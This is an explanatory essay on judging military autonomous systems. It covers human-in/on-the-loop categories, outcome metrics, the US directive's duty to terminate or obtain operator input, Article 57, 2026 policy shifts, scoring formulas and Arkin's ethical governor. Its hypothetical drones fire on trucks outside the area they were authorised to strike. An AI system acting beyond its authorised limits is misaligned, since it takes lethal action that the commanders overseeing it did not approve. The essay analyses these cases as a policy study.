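# How to judge military autonomous systems: effectiveness, restraint and deference to human authority

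## What are military autonomous systems, and how is their success usually measured?

Military autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task for an armed force without a person directing each step. Many are unarmed and fly reconnaissance, search for mines or haul supplies. Others can find and attack targets on their own. Armed forces have mostly judged these machines as they judge other equipment, by whether the job gets done. Under that standard, holding fire or passing a hard decision back to a commander does not count in a machine's favor. Engineers, lawyers, officers and diplomats argue about whether it should, and they often use the same words for different things.

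### Weapons, unarmed machines and advisers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets (choose what to attack and attack it) without further action by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" because the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all hold some version of it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines and missile-interception systems that navies and armies have owned for decades.

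A similar definition now has wide diplomatic backing. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on indiscriminate or excessively injurious arms, agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026. It covers lethal systems able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that only a system's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad because it could cover a gun that shoots only at missiles, since the debris can kill people if it lands on a town. Britain used a narrower definition in 2017, when its Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction". Almost nothing qualified,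 so the ministry could deny owning any such weapon. It has since softened the wording.

Unarmed machines fall outside all of these definitions. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), so a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route is an autonomous system but not an autonomous weapon. Software that only advises commanders is a separate category. One example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* distinguishes such tools from autonomous weapons by who selects the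 target. With an advisory tool, a person still does, though perhaps from a list that the software drew up.

### The human in, on and off the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. Three phrases describe the operator's place in that cycle.

With a human **in the loop**, the weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a person has chosen. The Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril, is a weapon of this kind, although it could probably operate with less human control. Its software can recognise and track targets, and Anduril has advertised the drone with the operator in a looser, supervisory role. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The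 drone would belong in a different category if it were used under different operating rules.

With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships, works this way. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that if more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and shoots at them automatically. He estimates that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including many automated defences of this sort.

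With a human **off the loop** (or "out of the loop"), nobody supervises the weapon after launch. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radar emitters, arguably fits. Russia deployed a newer example, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as able to find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Horowitz classes a radar-seeking missile as semi-autonomous because a pilot picks out an enemy radar before launching it, while Lundgren and Wood list such missiles among the weapons that already count as autonomous. The operator's role can also change in mid-flight. Some Ukrainian drones carry software that completes an attack if jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre. After that, operators can no longer call the drone off or receive queries from it. US policy does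 not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief that Horowitz (2025) set out to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

Military evaluators use measures of performance, which record how well a system does a specific task, such as identifying vehicles, and measures of effectiveness, which record whether the operation achieved its purpose. A system can do very well on measures of performance and badly on measures of effectiveness.

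Suppose a drone identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, and its mission is to stop ammunition trucks on a road without harming the civilians who also use it. In one day 1,000 vehicles pass, and 20 of them are ammunition trucks. The drone correctly identifies 19 of the 20, but it also mistakes 5% of the 980 civilian vehicles, or 49, for ammunition trucks. If it attacks every vehicle it has labelled an ammunition truck, it hits 68 vehicles, and 49 of those, or 72%, are civilian. The mission fails badly even though the 95% figure is accurate, because when targets are rare, a small error rate among the other vehicles can produce more false targets than real ones. A drone that identified every vehicle correctly could also fail if the enemy moved the ammunition by boat.

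Tests mostly record performance. Testers count how many targets the sensors detected out of those present, and how many false alarms they raised. They record hits and misses, the time from detection to impact, and the aircraft and ammunition used up for each success. Reliability usually means hours of operation between failures, or the share of sorties that a system completes. Most public descriptions of such testing are American. The US Department of Defense, announcing its revised directive in 2023, asked for proof of "performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". The emphasis on results in the field has grown since then. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter on the Pentagon's plans for buying autonomous systems: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine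 which systems scale, and which are cut."

Testers look at more than hits. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices in testing and evaluation and sorted them along eight dimensions, including robustness, security, safety and how well people and machines work together. They distinguish testing, which generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges that data against stated criteria. A flight log in which a drone held fire 900 times is test data. Whoever writes the evaluation criteria determines whether it counts as a success, a failure or irrelevant, and would have to decide at that point whether to credit restraint.

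### Orders and law

Criteria for the use of force have to start from what commanders order and what the law allows.

**Rules of engagement** are orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used. They can be much stricter than the law. For example, a commander may forbid attacks near a border for diplomatic reasons, even on plainly lawful targets.

**Commander's intent** is a commander's statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when plans fail. An officer ordered to destroy a bridge, who knows that the purpose is to delay a column of tanks, can leave the bridge standing once the tanks have turned back, but a machine given only the bridge's coordinates has no basis for doing so.

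International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) summarizes the three most relevant principles as duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. It depends on more than appearance. A soldier who is surrendering looks much like one who is not, and attacking the first is a crime.
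- **Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures military advantage. It depends on the wider plan, and it can change within the hour.
- **Precaution** requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller weapon or waiting. It applies before an attack and during it.

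The states that met in Geneva in September 2026 accepted that complying with this law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Their final text omitted earlier references to predictability and reliability, the qualities a tester would try to measure.

### Restraint, limits of authority and deferral

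Discussions of "responsible" military autonomy tend to treat three behaviours as one. **Restraint** means using less force than the system could have used, or none. A drone that drops no bombs because its release is jammed is not showing restraint. **Recognising the limits of authority** means detecting that a decision falls outside the targets, places, times and kinds of action that a commander has authorised the system to handle alone. **Deferral** means passing a decision to a human instead of the system deciding for itself whether to act.

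Effectiveness, restraint and deference to human authority can each exist without the others. Imagine a commander who sends an armed drone to patrol the east bank of a river until dawn, with authority to destroy military trucks there. The west bank is off limits because friendly troops are operating there. Three manufacturers offer a drone for the job.

The first manufacturer's drone shows only restraint. A filter blocks the weapon whenever the camera detects unarmed people near a target, so the drone holds fire when it finds a military truck parked among farm workers. But it stores no map of the boundary and cannot consult an operator, so it destroys the next truck, which is alone on the west bank.

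The second manufacturer's software compares each truck's position and the time with the commander's order. It correctly labels a truck on the west bank as out of bounds, but a programming fault sends the label to the mission log and not to the weapon controls, so the drone fires. The system detected the limit of its authority but did not hold fire or refer the decision to a human.

The third manufacturer's drone sends an operator a picture of every truck and waits for approval. It has no boundary map and no filter for bystanders. At midnight it sends a picture of a lone military truck on the east bank, which its orders plainly covered. This is over-escalation, which means deferring a decision that the system was authorised and able to make. An hour later a tired operator approves a truck on the west bank, and the drone fires. Although the drone defers constantly, any care taken in choosing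 targets comes from the operator.

Each behaviour needs its own test. The first drone would pass a trial held entirely on the east bank, with actors playing farm workers, but that trial would not show what the drone does at the river.

The limits of a system's authority are also often harder to locate than a river. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them down one at a time. The chair of the Geneva talks explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified, and not a class of objects from which the system makes its own choice. A drone that looks for any tank in the area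 is arguably choosing from a class. To recognise this, its software would have to detect that the formation its commander approved no longer exists, which is much harder than reading a map.

### Four outcomes of a decision to use force

Once a system has decided for itself whether to attack, there are four possible results.

| | The target was lawful, authorised and worth attacking | The target should not have been attacked |
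|---|---|---|
| **The system attacks** | Correct engagement | Wrongful engagement |
| **The system holds fire** | Missed engagement | Correct restraint |

Besides civilians, the right-hand column includes a military truck on the forbidden bank of the river and a lawful target whose destruction would defeat the purpose of the operation.

The drone on the ammunition road produced 19 correct engagements, 49 wrongful engagements, one missed engagement and 931 cases of correct restraint. A count of targets destroyed would be 68 if it included every wreck, or 19 if investigators first excluded the wrongful engagements. Neither count would include the 932 vehicles that the drone left alone. Suppose a more cautious drone destroyed 15 ammunition trucks and two civilian vehicles on the same road. Counting every wreck, its total would be 17, a quarter of the first drone's, and it would lose the contract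 if the buyer compared only those totals.

Counting correct restraint also has a weakness, because a drone that never took off would have spared all 980 civilian vehicles. Most of the 931 actually spared were probably buses and family cars that no competent system would mistake for a military truck.

Counts of destroyed targets dominate partly because a wreck can be photographed, while holding fire leaves no physical trace. To judge a decision to hold fire, someone has to keep the sensor recording and establish what the vehicle really was. If the drone wrongly spares a vehicle carrying ammunition, the mistake may be discovered only when the ammunition arrives. Decisions that the drone defers to a person are harder still to record, because they can't be classified as right or wrong until the person answers, and that person is then partly responsible for the result.

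## What do current laws and policies require when a system reaches its limits?

Some existing rules treat stopping or asking a person as correct behavior for a weapon. The most detailed public one is the American Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. An older treaty requires most of the world's armed forces to call off attacks on unlawful targets, whatever weapons they use. Neither the directive nor the treaty sets a numerical standard for testing drones. During 2026, American, British and UN officials reopened the question of how much a person must decide.

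### The duty to terminate or ask

In its main rule on limits, the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints, consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

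The drone with authority to destroy military trucks on the east bank of a river until dawn is closing on a truck when the truck crosses a bridge to the west bank. The drone can no longer finish the attack inside its area, so it must break off or get an operator's approval to continue. If jamming has cut the radio link, it can't get approval and must break off.

Stopping and asking are therefore design requirements. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its design includes this behaviour, and that the design and the planned use account for risks to "non-targets". So the drone passes a trial if it turns back at the bridge, even though it doesn't destroy the truck.

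Three officials review the weapon again before fielding, with a different under secretary among them, but they check it against a more general list. They confirm that tests have assessed reliability and effectiveness, that commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force, and that operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. The list does not repeat the requirement to terminate the engagement or seek operator input. Testers still have to cover that requirement under the directive's general policy, but no senior official has to certify separately that the finished weapon meets it as designed.

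Some weapons, including supervised guns that defend ships against missiles, are exempt from the senior review, but the requirement to terminate an engagement or seek operator input still applies to them. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but the waiver clause does not extend to the underlying design policy.

The directive also discourages excessive caution. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level without giving up the mission. Designers are not supposed to reduce the risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging may be right for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

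### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already required a system to terminate an engagement or ask a human operator for input. The later revision made this requirement broader in some respects and less strict in others.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Testing and training "will ensure" the behaviour | They "will provide sufficient confidence" in it |
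| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Contact with the operator | "Seek" further input | "Obtain" further input |
| Loss of the radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reviews the new text clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". Human Rights Watch agrees, and notes that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new directive and never in the old one.

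The older word, however, was stronger than any test can justify. Suppose the drone meets the river boundary in 300 trials and breaks off every time. A drone that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. Testers could therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and both figures assume that the trials resemble combat. "Sufficient confidence" describes what testing provides more accurately, but the directive doesn't state the confidence level or the failure rate that would make it a standard.

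Adding geography made the clause stricter. The 2012 version would have counted dawn as a limit on the drone, but not the river. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" has received less attention, but it affects what deferral requires. Read literally, the old wording let a drone carry on after sending a query, even if no one answered. The new wording requires it to get an answer before continuing.

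The rule on lost links, by contrast, became less explicit in 2023. The 2012 text included an explicit instruction to designers of semi-autonomous drones for when a weapon loses contact with its operators. Designers now have to infer that instruction from the 2023 text. Under both versions, a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact would normally need senior approval.

Officials played all this down. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, told Inside Defense that it was "not a major policy change".

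### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not specify how often a system should defer to its operator. A drone could comply whether it asks about every truck or never asks, as long as it stays within its limits or ends the engagement. Asking too often does not violate the duty to terminate or ask, and only the general requirement that weapons be effective discourages it. The directive also gives no preference between terminating and asking.

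The directive also sets no error threshold. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expected this to help settle how safe a weapon must be before approval. The directive does not require the under secretary to publish the thresholds, or to set one for wrongly continuing an attack.

The third gap is in the policy's opening requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. On that reading, the commander who sent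 the drone to the river at dusk may have exercised all the judgment the policy requires.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it expressly provides for weapons with a human only on the loop. Pentagon spokespeople often describe a stricter rule. One official told NOTUS, an American news site, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

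A weapon can stop at its limits only if it, or someone watching it, detects them. A clock and a map are enough to detect a time limit such as dawn or a boundary such as a river, but not to determine whether an attack approved against one tank formation is still within its limits after the tanks have scattered. The directive makes the commander's intentions the standard, but the software can check only those that someone has translated into constraints.

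Software that commands weapons is another difficulty. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, an American think tank, argues that officials still apply the directive's definition mainly to the drone or munition that delivers force. Programs that merge sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike may soon select targets themselves, and Bondar and Mande want the definition to include them. Otherwise, a drone could stay within its limits while the upstream program that set them was under no equivalent requirement to stop or ask.

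### The legal duty to call off an attack

The directive is an internal policy on what American forces may build, field and use, while Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is international law on attacks. Under paragraph 2(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as an ambulance does, or that the attack would be disproportionate.

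Britain, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither. The ICRC regards the core of the duty as customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol. Its wording of the duty is to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack.

The duty under Article 57 is narrower than the directive's in one respect. A lone military truck on the forbidden west bank is still a lawful target, so the commander's order, not Article 57, gives the drone's operators a reason to call off the attack. When Article 57 does apply, it requires the attack to stop but doesn't require anyone to refer the decision upward.

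Paragraph 2(b) of Article 57 does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, although other parts of the article address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend. That would include a pilot, a commander with a working radio or a drone operator with an abort button, but not the drone itself, because the law of war places duties on states and people. The American directive likewise requires the "persons" who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the law.

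A machine cannot breach Article 57, but its failure to stop can be part of a breach by people or by a state. For example, an operator might send a weapon to attack a vehicle they believe is an ammunition truck, but which turns out to be an ambulance as the weapon approaches.

If the operator sees the red cross on the video feed and has time to abort, but lets the attack continue, the breach is clear. If jamming has cut the feed and the weapon cannot recognise ambulances, nobody who could have stopped the attack knew that anything was wrong, so the legal question becomes whether the launch was lawful. Article 57 also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify targets and to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons. Planners would have trouble showing that they had done this if they sent a weapon that could neither be recalled nor recognise ambulances down a road that ambulances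 were known to use.

The harder case is a weapon that correctly identifies the vehicle as an ambulance and then, because of a software fault, attacks it anyway. Paragraph 2(b) depends on whether the vehicle's status "becomes apparent", and the treaty does not specify to whom. The paragraph may not apply if the status must be apparent to a person. But if a state is responsible for what its weapon's sensors detected, the failure to stop looks like a breach by that state. The drafters were writing about human attackers and did not settle the point. For compensation, the protocol makes a warring state responsible for the acts of its armed forces, whereas convicting an individual of a crime generally requires proof of that person's intent or knowledge.

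Commanders who intend to rely on a weapon to call off its own attacks therefore have a legal reason to want evidence that it will do so, which a record of hits on valid targets would not provide.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces choose what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report in June. In current practice, according to the manual, a human in the loop initiates each action. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

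If a person must initiate an attack, nothing happens until they act, but if software initiates it while a person monitors, the attack goes ahead unless that person intervenes. Restraint then depends on the person noticing a mistake in time. Directive 3000.09 already permits supervised weapons of this kind, so the new chapter does not contradict it, but the chapter does make an exception for fast-moving defence look like a general trend.

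The same manual warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The new chapter is a forecast and does not authorize anyone to field such a weapon, which would still have to satisfy the directive.

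On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which comes close to calling for systems that recognise the limits of their authority. But the memorandum does not call for deferral. It defines "controllability" as people's ability to monitor and correct a system, so whoever is monitoring the system has to notice a problem.

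The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, connects this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic over contractual limits on the use of its models. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both judge the memorandum partly on whether humans stay accountable. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden-era policy than change, though he notes that what the directive's update contained was unknown.

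By December 5, three months after the deadline, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. Unpublished changes may exist. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that notice need not be public. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still using the directive's vocabulary in November. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* quotes him as saying, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period."

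### Britain and the United Nations

Since 2022, British policy has required human involvement suited to the context for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. Some British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which drew on a *Financial Times* report. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The proposal became public in June while officials were still debating it, and it is unclear how much it would change a policy that already allows people to set limits in advance.

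An earlier draft of the September UN text in Geneva would have required a person to verify any military target identified by AI before a strike. American and Russian delegates had this requirement removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. Read literally, the requirement would have fixed the deferral rate for AI-identified targets at 100%. Neither the American directive nor Article 57 contains anything like it. It would also have outlawed some useful behaviour, since a person has no time to check each missile in a salvo before a ship's defensive gun must fire.

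The states met again in November and agreed on November 21 to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some governments had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, a newsletter that compiled several outlets' reports. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Britain was among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to *The Guardian*.

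By December 2026, the UN process had produced a mandate to draft rules by 2028, but no rules yet. The drafters must work by consensus, so any one government can block a requirement that a system stop or ask a human for instructions when it reaches its limits. The states also had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

### Is a flexible standard enforceable?

Defenders of the American approach argue that the right amount of human judgment differs from weapon to weapon and changes with technology. Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues drafted the directive to be adaptable. Republican Senator Mike Rounds warned in the same article that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. American diplomats argued to the UN in November that non-binding rules can be adopted and updated faster than a treaty, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана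 на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian report based on *Newsweek*. They also argued that such rules avoid separate legal regimes for the states that ratify a treaty, and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

Bondar and Mande make a military argument against "indefinite caution", which they write "is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from every autonomous attack it makes in Ukraine. They want American forces to experiment in training, where mistakes do less harm. Some advocates of "maximum lethality" go further and treat restraint mainly as a hindrance. A single deferral rate would suit neither a missile-defence gun nor a drone that patrols all night, even if one rejects that view.

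Critics answer that nobody can enforce a standard that doesn't say what it requires. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. A commander accused of using too little judgment can reply that the level was appropriate to the circumstances, and there is no agreed measure for testing that claim. The directive also covers only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

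The review process has also been hard to observe. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly acknowledged in 2019, seven years after the directive created the senior review, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. When Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 whether any had done so since, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials follow the rule carefully, have never had to apply it because no proposed weapon required review, or have let weapons through without a review they should have had.

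The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets from 2021. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The tenets come from a memo and carry less weight than the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a duty to stop is of limited use if nobody records whether a deployed weapon stops when required.

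The need for flexibility is a persuasive reason not to set the same numerical threshold for every weapon, but a much weaker reason not to set a separate one for each. A threshold in one drone's test plan can change with the drone, without a new directive or treaty. The directive already calls for an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds, and these could include the highest acceptable rate of attacks continued past a limit, or of needless queries to an operator.

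Congress has moved towards requiring disclosure. The defence secretary must report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would add reports of incidents and details of safety tests. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it also leaves undefined. A House provision would require guidelines for software that recommends or influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover some of the programs that worry Bondar and Mande. In July, it was uncertain whether the provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI would win final passage, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,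 Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Even if they pass, the incident reports will mostly cover attacks that went wrong. Congress would have to request separate counts to learn how often a weapon correctly broke off an attack or asked a human when it had no need to.

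## Should restraint count as success, or only as a limit on how success is pursued?

Even if Congress obtained a count of the attacks a weapon correctly broke off, someone would still have to decide how much the count matters. An evaluator can make restraint a condition every weapon must meet, deduct points for failures of restraint, or rank weapons by restraint before considering anything else. The choice of method can change which weapon scores best on the same test data.

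### Three formulas and two drones

Suppose two drones go through the same simulated trial on a road used by 100 ammunition trucks and several thousand civilian vehicles. The aggressive drone destroys 90 trucks and hits four civilian vehicles. The cautious drone destroys 70 trucks and hits one civilian vehicle. In the formulas below, T is the number of trucks destroyed and C is the number of civilian vehicles hit.

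A **fixed constraint** disqualifies any drone that exceeds a limit, L, and ranks the others on mission value alone:

Score = T if C ≤ L; otherwise the drone fails

A **weighted term** charges a price, p, for each civilian vehicle, which extra trucks can outweigh:

Score = T − (p × C)

With a **higher-ranked goal**, the evaluator compares civilian vehicles first and looks at trucks only to break a tie:

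Lower C wins; if C is equal, higher T wins

| Rule | Aggressive drone | Cautious drone | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint, limit of 5 | 90 | 70 | Aggressive |
| Fixed constraint, limit of 2 | Fails | 70 | Cautious |
| Weighted term, price of 5 | 70 | 65 | Aggressive |
| Weighted term, price of 10 | 50 | 60 | Cautious |
| Higher-ranked goal | C = 4 | C = 1 | Cautious |

An armed force that makes restraint a requirement must also decide where to set the limit, and that choice matters just as much. A limit of zero would rule out both drones. A fixed limit also gives manufacturers no reason to improve restraint once their systems meet it.

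The weighted term does reward every improvement, but someone has to choose the weight, p. The two drones tie when p is about 6.7, and any choice of p implies a judgment about how many destroyed ammunition trucks justify hitting a civilian car. A simple weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that a sensible commander might prefer. A drone that destroys 74 trucks and hits two civilian vehicles would lose to the cautious drone at any p above four and to the aggressive drone at any p below eight, so no value of p would make it the winner.

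Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) note in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* that more complicated formulas can avoid this weakness. They propose a method for simulations that compare far more military options than people could judge one by one. People choose the ethical measures beforehand and pick from a shortlist afterwards, while software sets the weights according to how much each measure varies across the simulations. In one of their examples, casualties that stay high in every scenario vary little and so deserve less weight. This weighting may help a commander choose among bad options, but a buyer also needs a criterion that can reject all of them.

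Ranking restraint above effectiveness avoids having to say how many destroyed trucks would offset hitting one civilian vehicle, but it can let chance decide the result. If the two drones were equally likely to hit civilian vehicles, five mistakes would still split 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. The drone with fewer mistakes would then win even if it had destroyed only one truck.

### Arkin's ethical governor

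Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a detailed design around fixed constraints. Communications of the ACM traced the work to a project he proposed to the US Army Research Office in 2006, and reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system. In 2009, Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated one part of it, the "ethical governor", in simulation. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out.

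1. The control software proposes an attack. In the demonstrations it did this whenever it identified an enemy target, so all the restraint had to come from the governor.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". The design also calls for a measure of certainty about what the target is. If certainty is below the mission's threshold, the drone may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
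3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Those that come from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special "two-key" permission. Those that come from the rules of engagement change with each mission. A single match blocks the attack.
4. The governor looks for an order that requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, it blocks the attack, so mere permission to fire is not enough.
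5. The governor searches for the combination of weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings. If the expected harm is still too high for a target of that importance, it tries a less powerful weapon, and it blocks the attack once it has run out of weapons to try.
6. The governor lets the attack go ahead, or cancels it and reports which rule was responsible, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

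In one demonstration, a simulated drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the kill zone, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a point where releasing a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

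The governor therefore combines fixed constraints with a trade-off. Prohibitions hold however important the target is, but step 5 weighs harm to bystanders against the target's importance, which is rated on a five-point scale. At the lowest rating it allows no collateral damage, and at the highest it allows a great deal. The values were hypothetical, and a real army would have to choose its own.

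The cemetery case also shows how a legal rule can change when engineers turn it into code. The prohibition's text forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form blocks attacks on any target *near* a cultural landmark. The law does not ban all such attacks. An enemy who learned of the coded rule could park beside monuments to avoid attack.

A more basic limitation is that the governor relies on whatever the sensors report. If they label a wedding procession an enemy convoy, every later step can work as designed and the governor can still approve the attack. Arkin and colleagues called accurate identification a major assumption of the research. Their demonstrations show that the logic runs, but no one can estimate an error rate from two hand-built scenes. Arkin later turned to Autonomy Readiness Levels, a proposed score for how demanding a situation can be before a system can no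 longer handle it legally and ethically.

### Why armed forces value restraint

The law is a reason to measure restraint, but it supports treating restraint as a fixed limit more than rewarding it as success. An army doesn't reward soldiers for not shooting prisoners. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* describes international law as an "invariant baseline" beneath the choices that governments and commanders make. Above that baseline, they decide how much additional restraint a war calls for. They may want a great deal when fighting insurgents among civilians in an allied country, and much less in a war of attrition against a major power. Counting this additional restraint as part of success, with a weight that commanders can change, suits it better than a permanent limit does.

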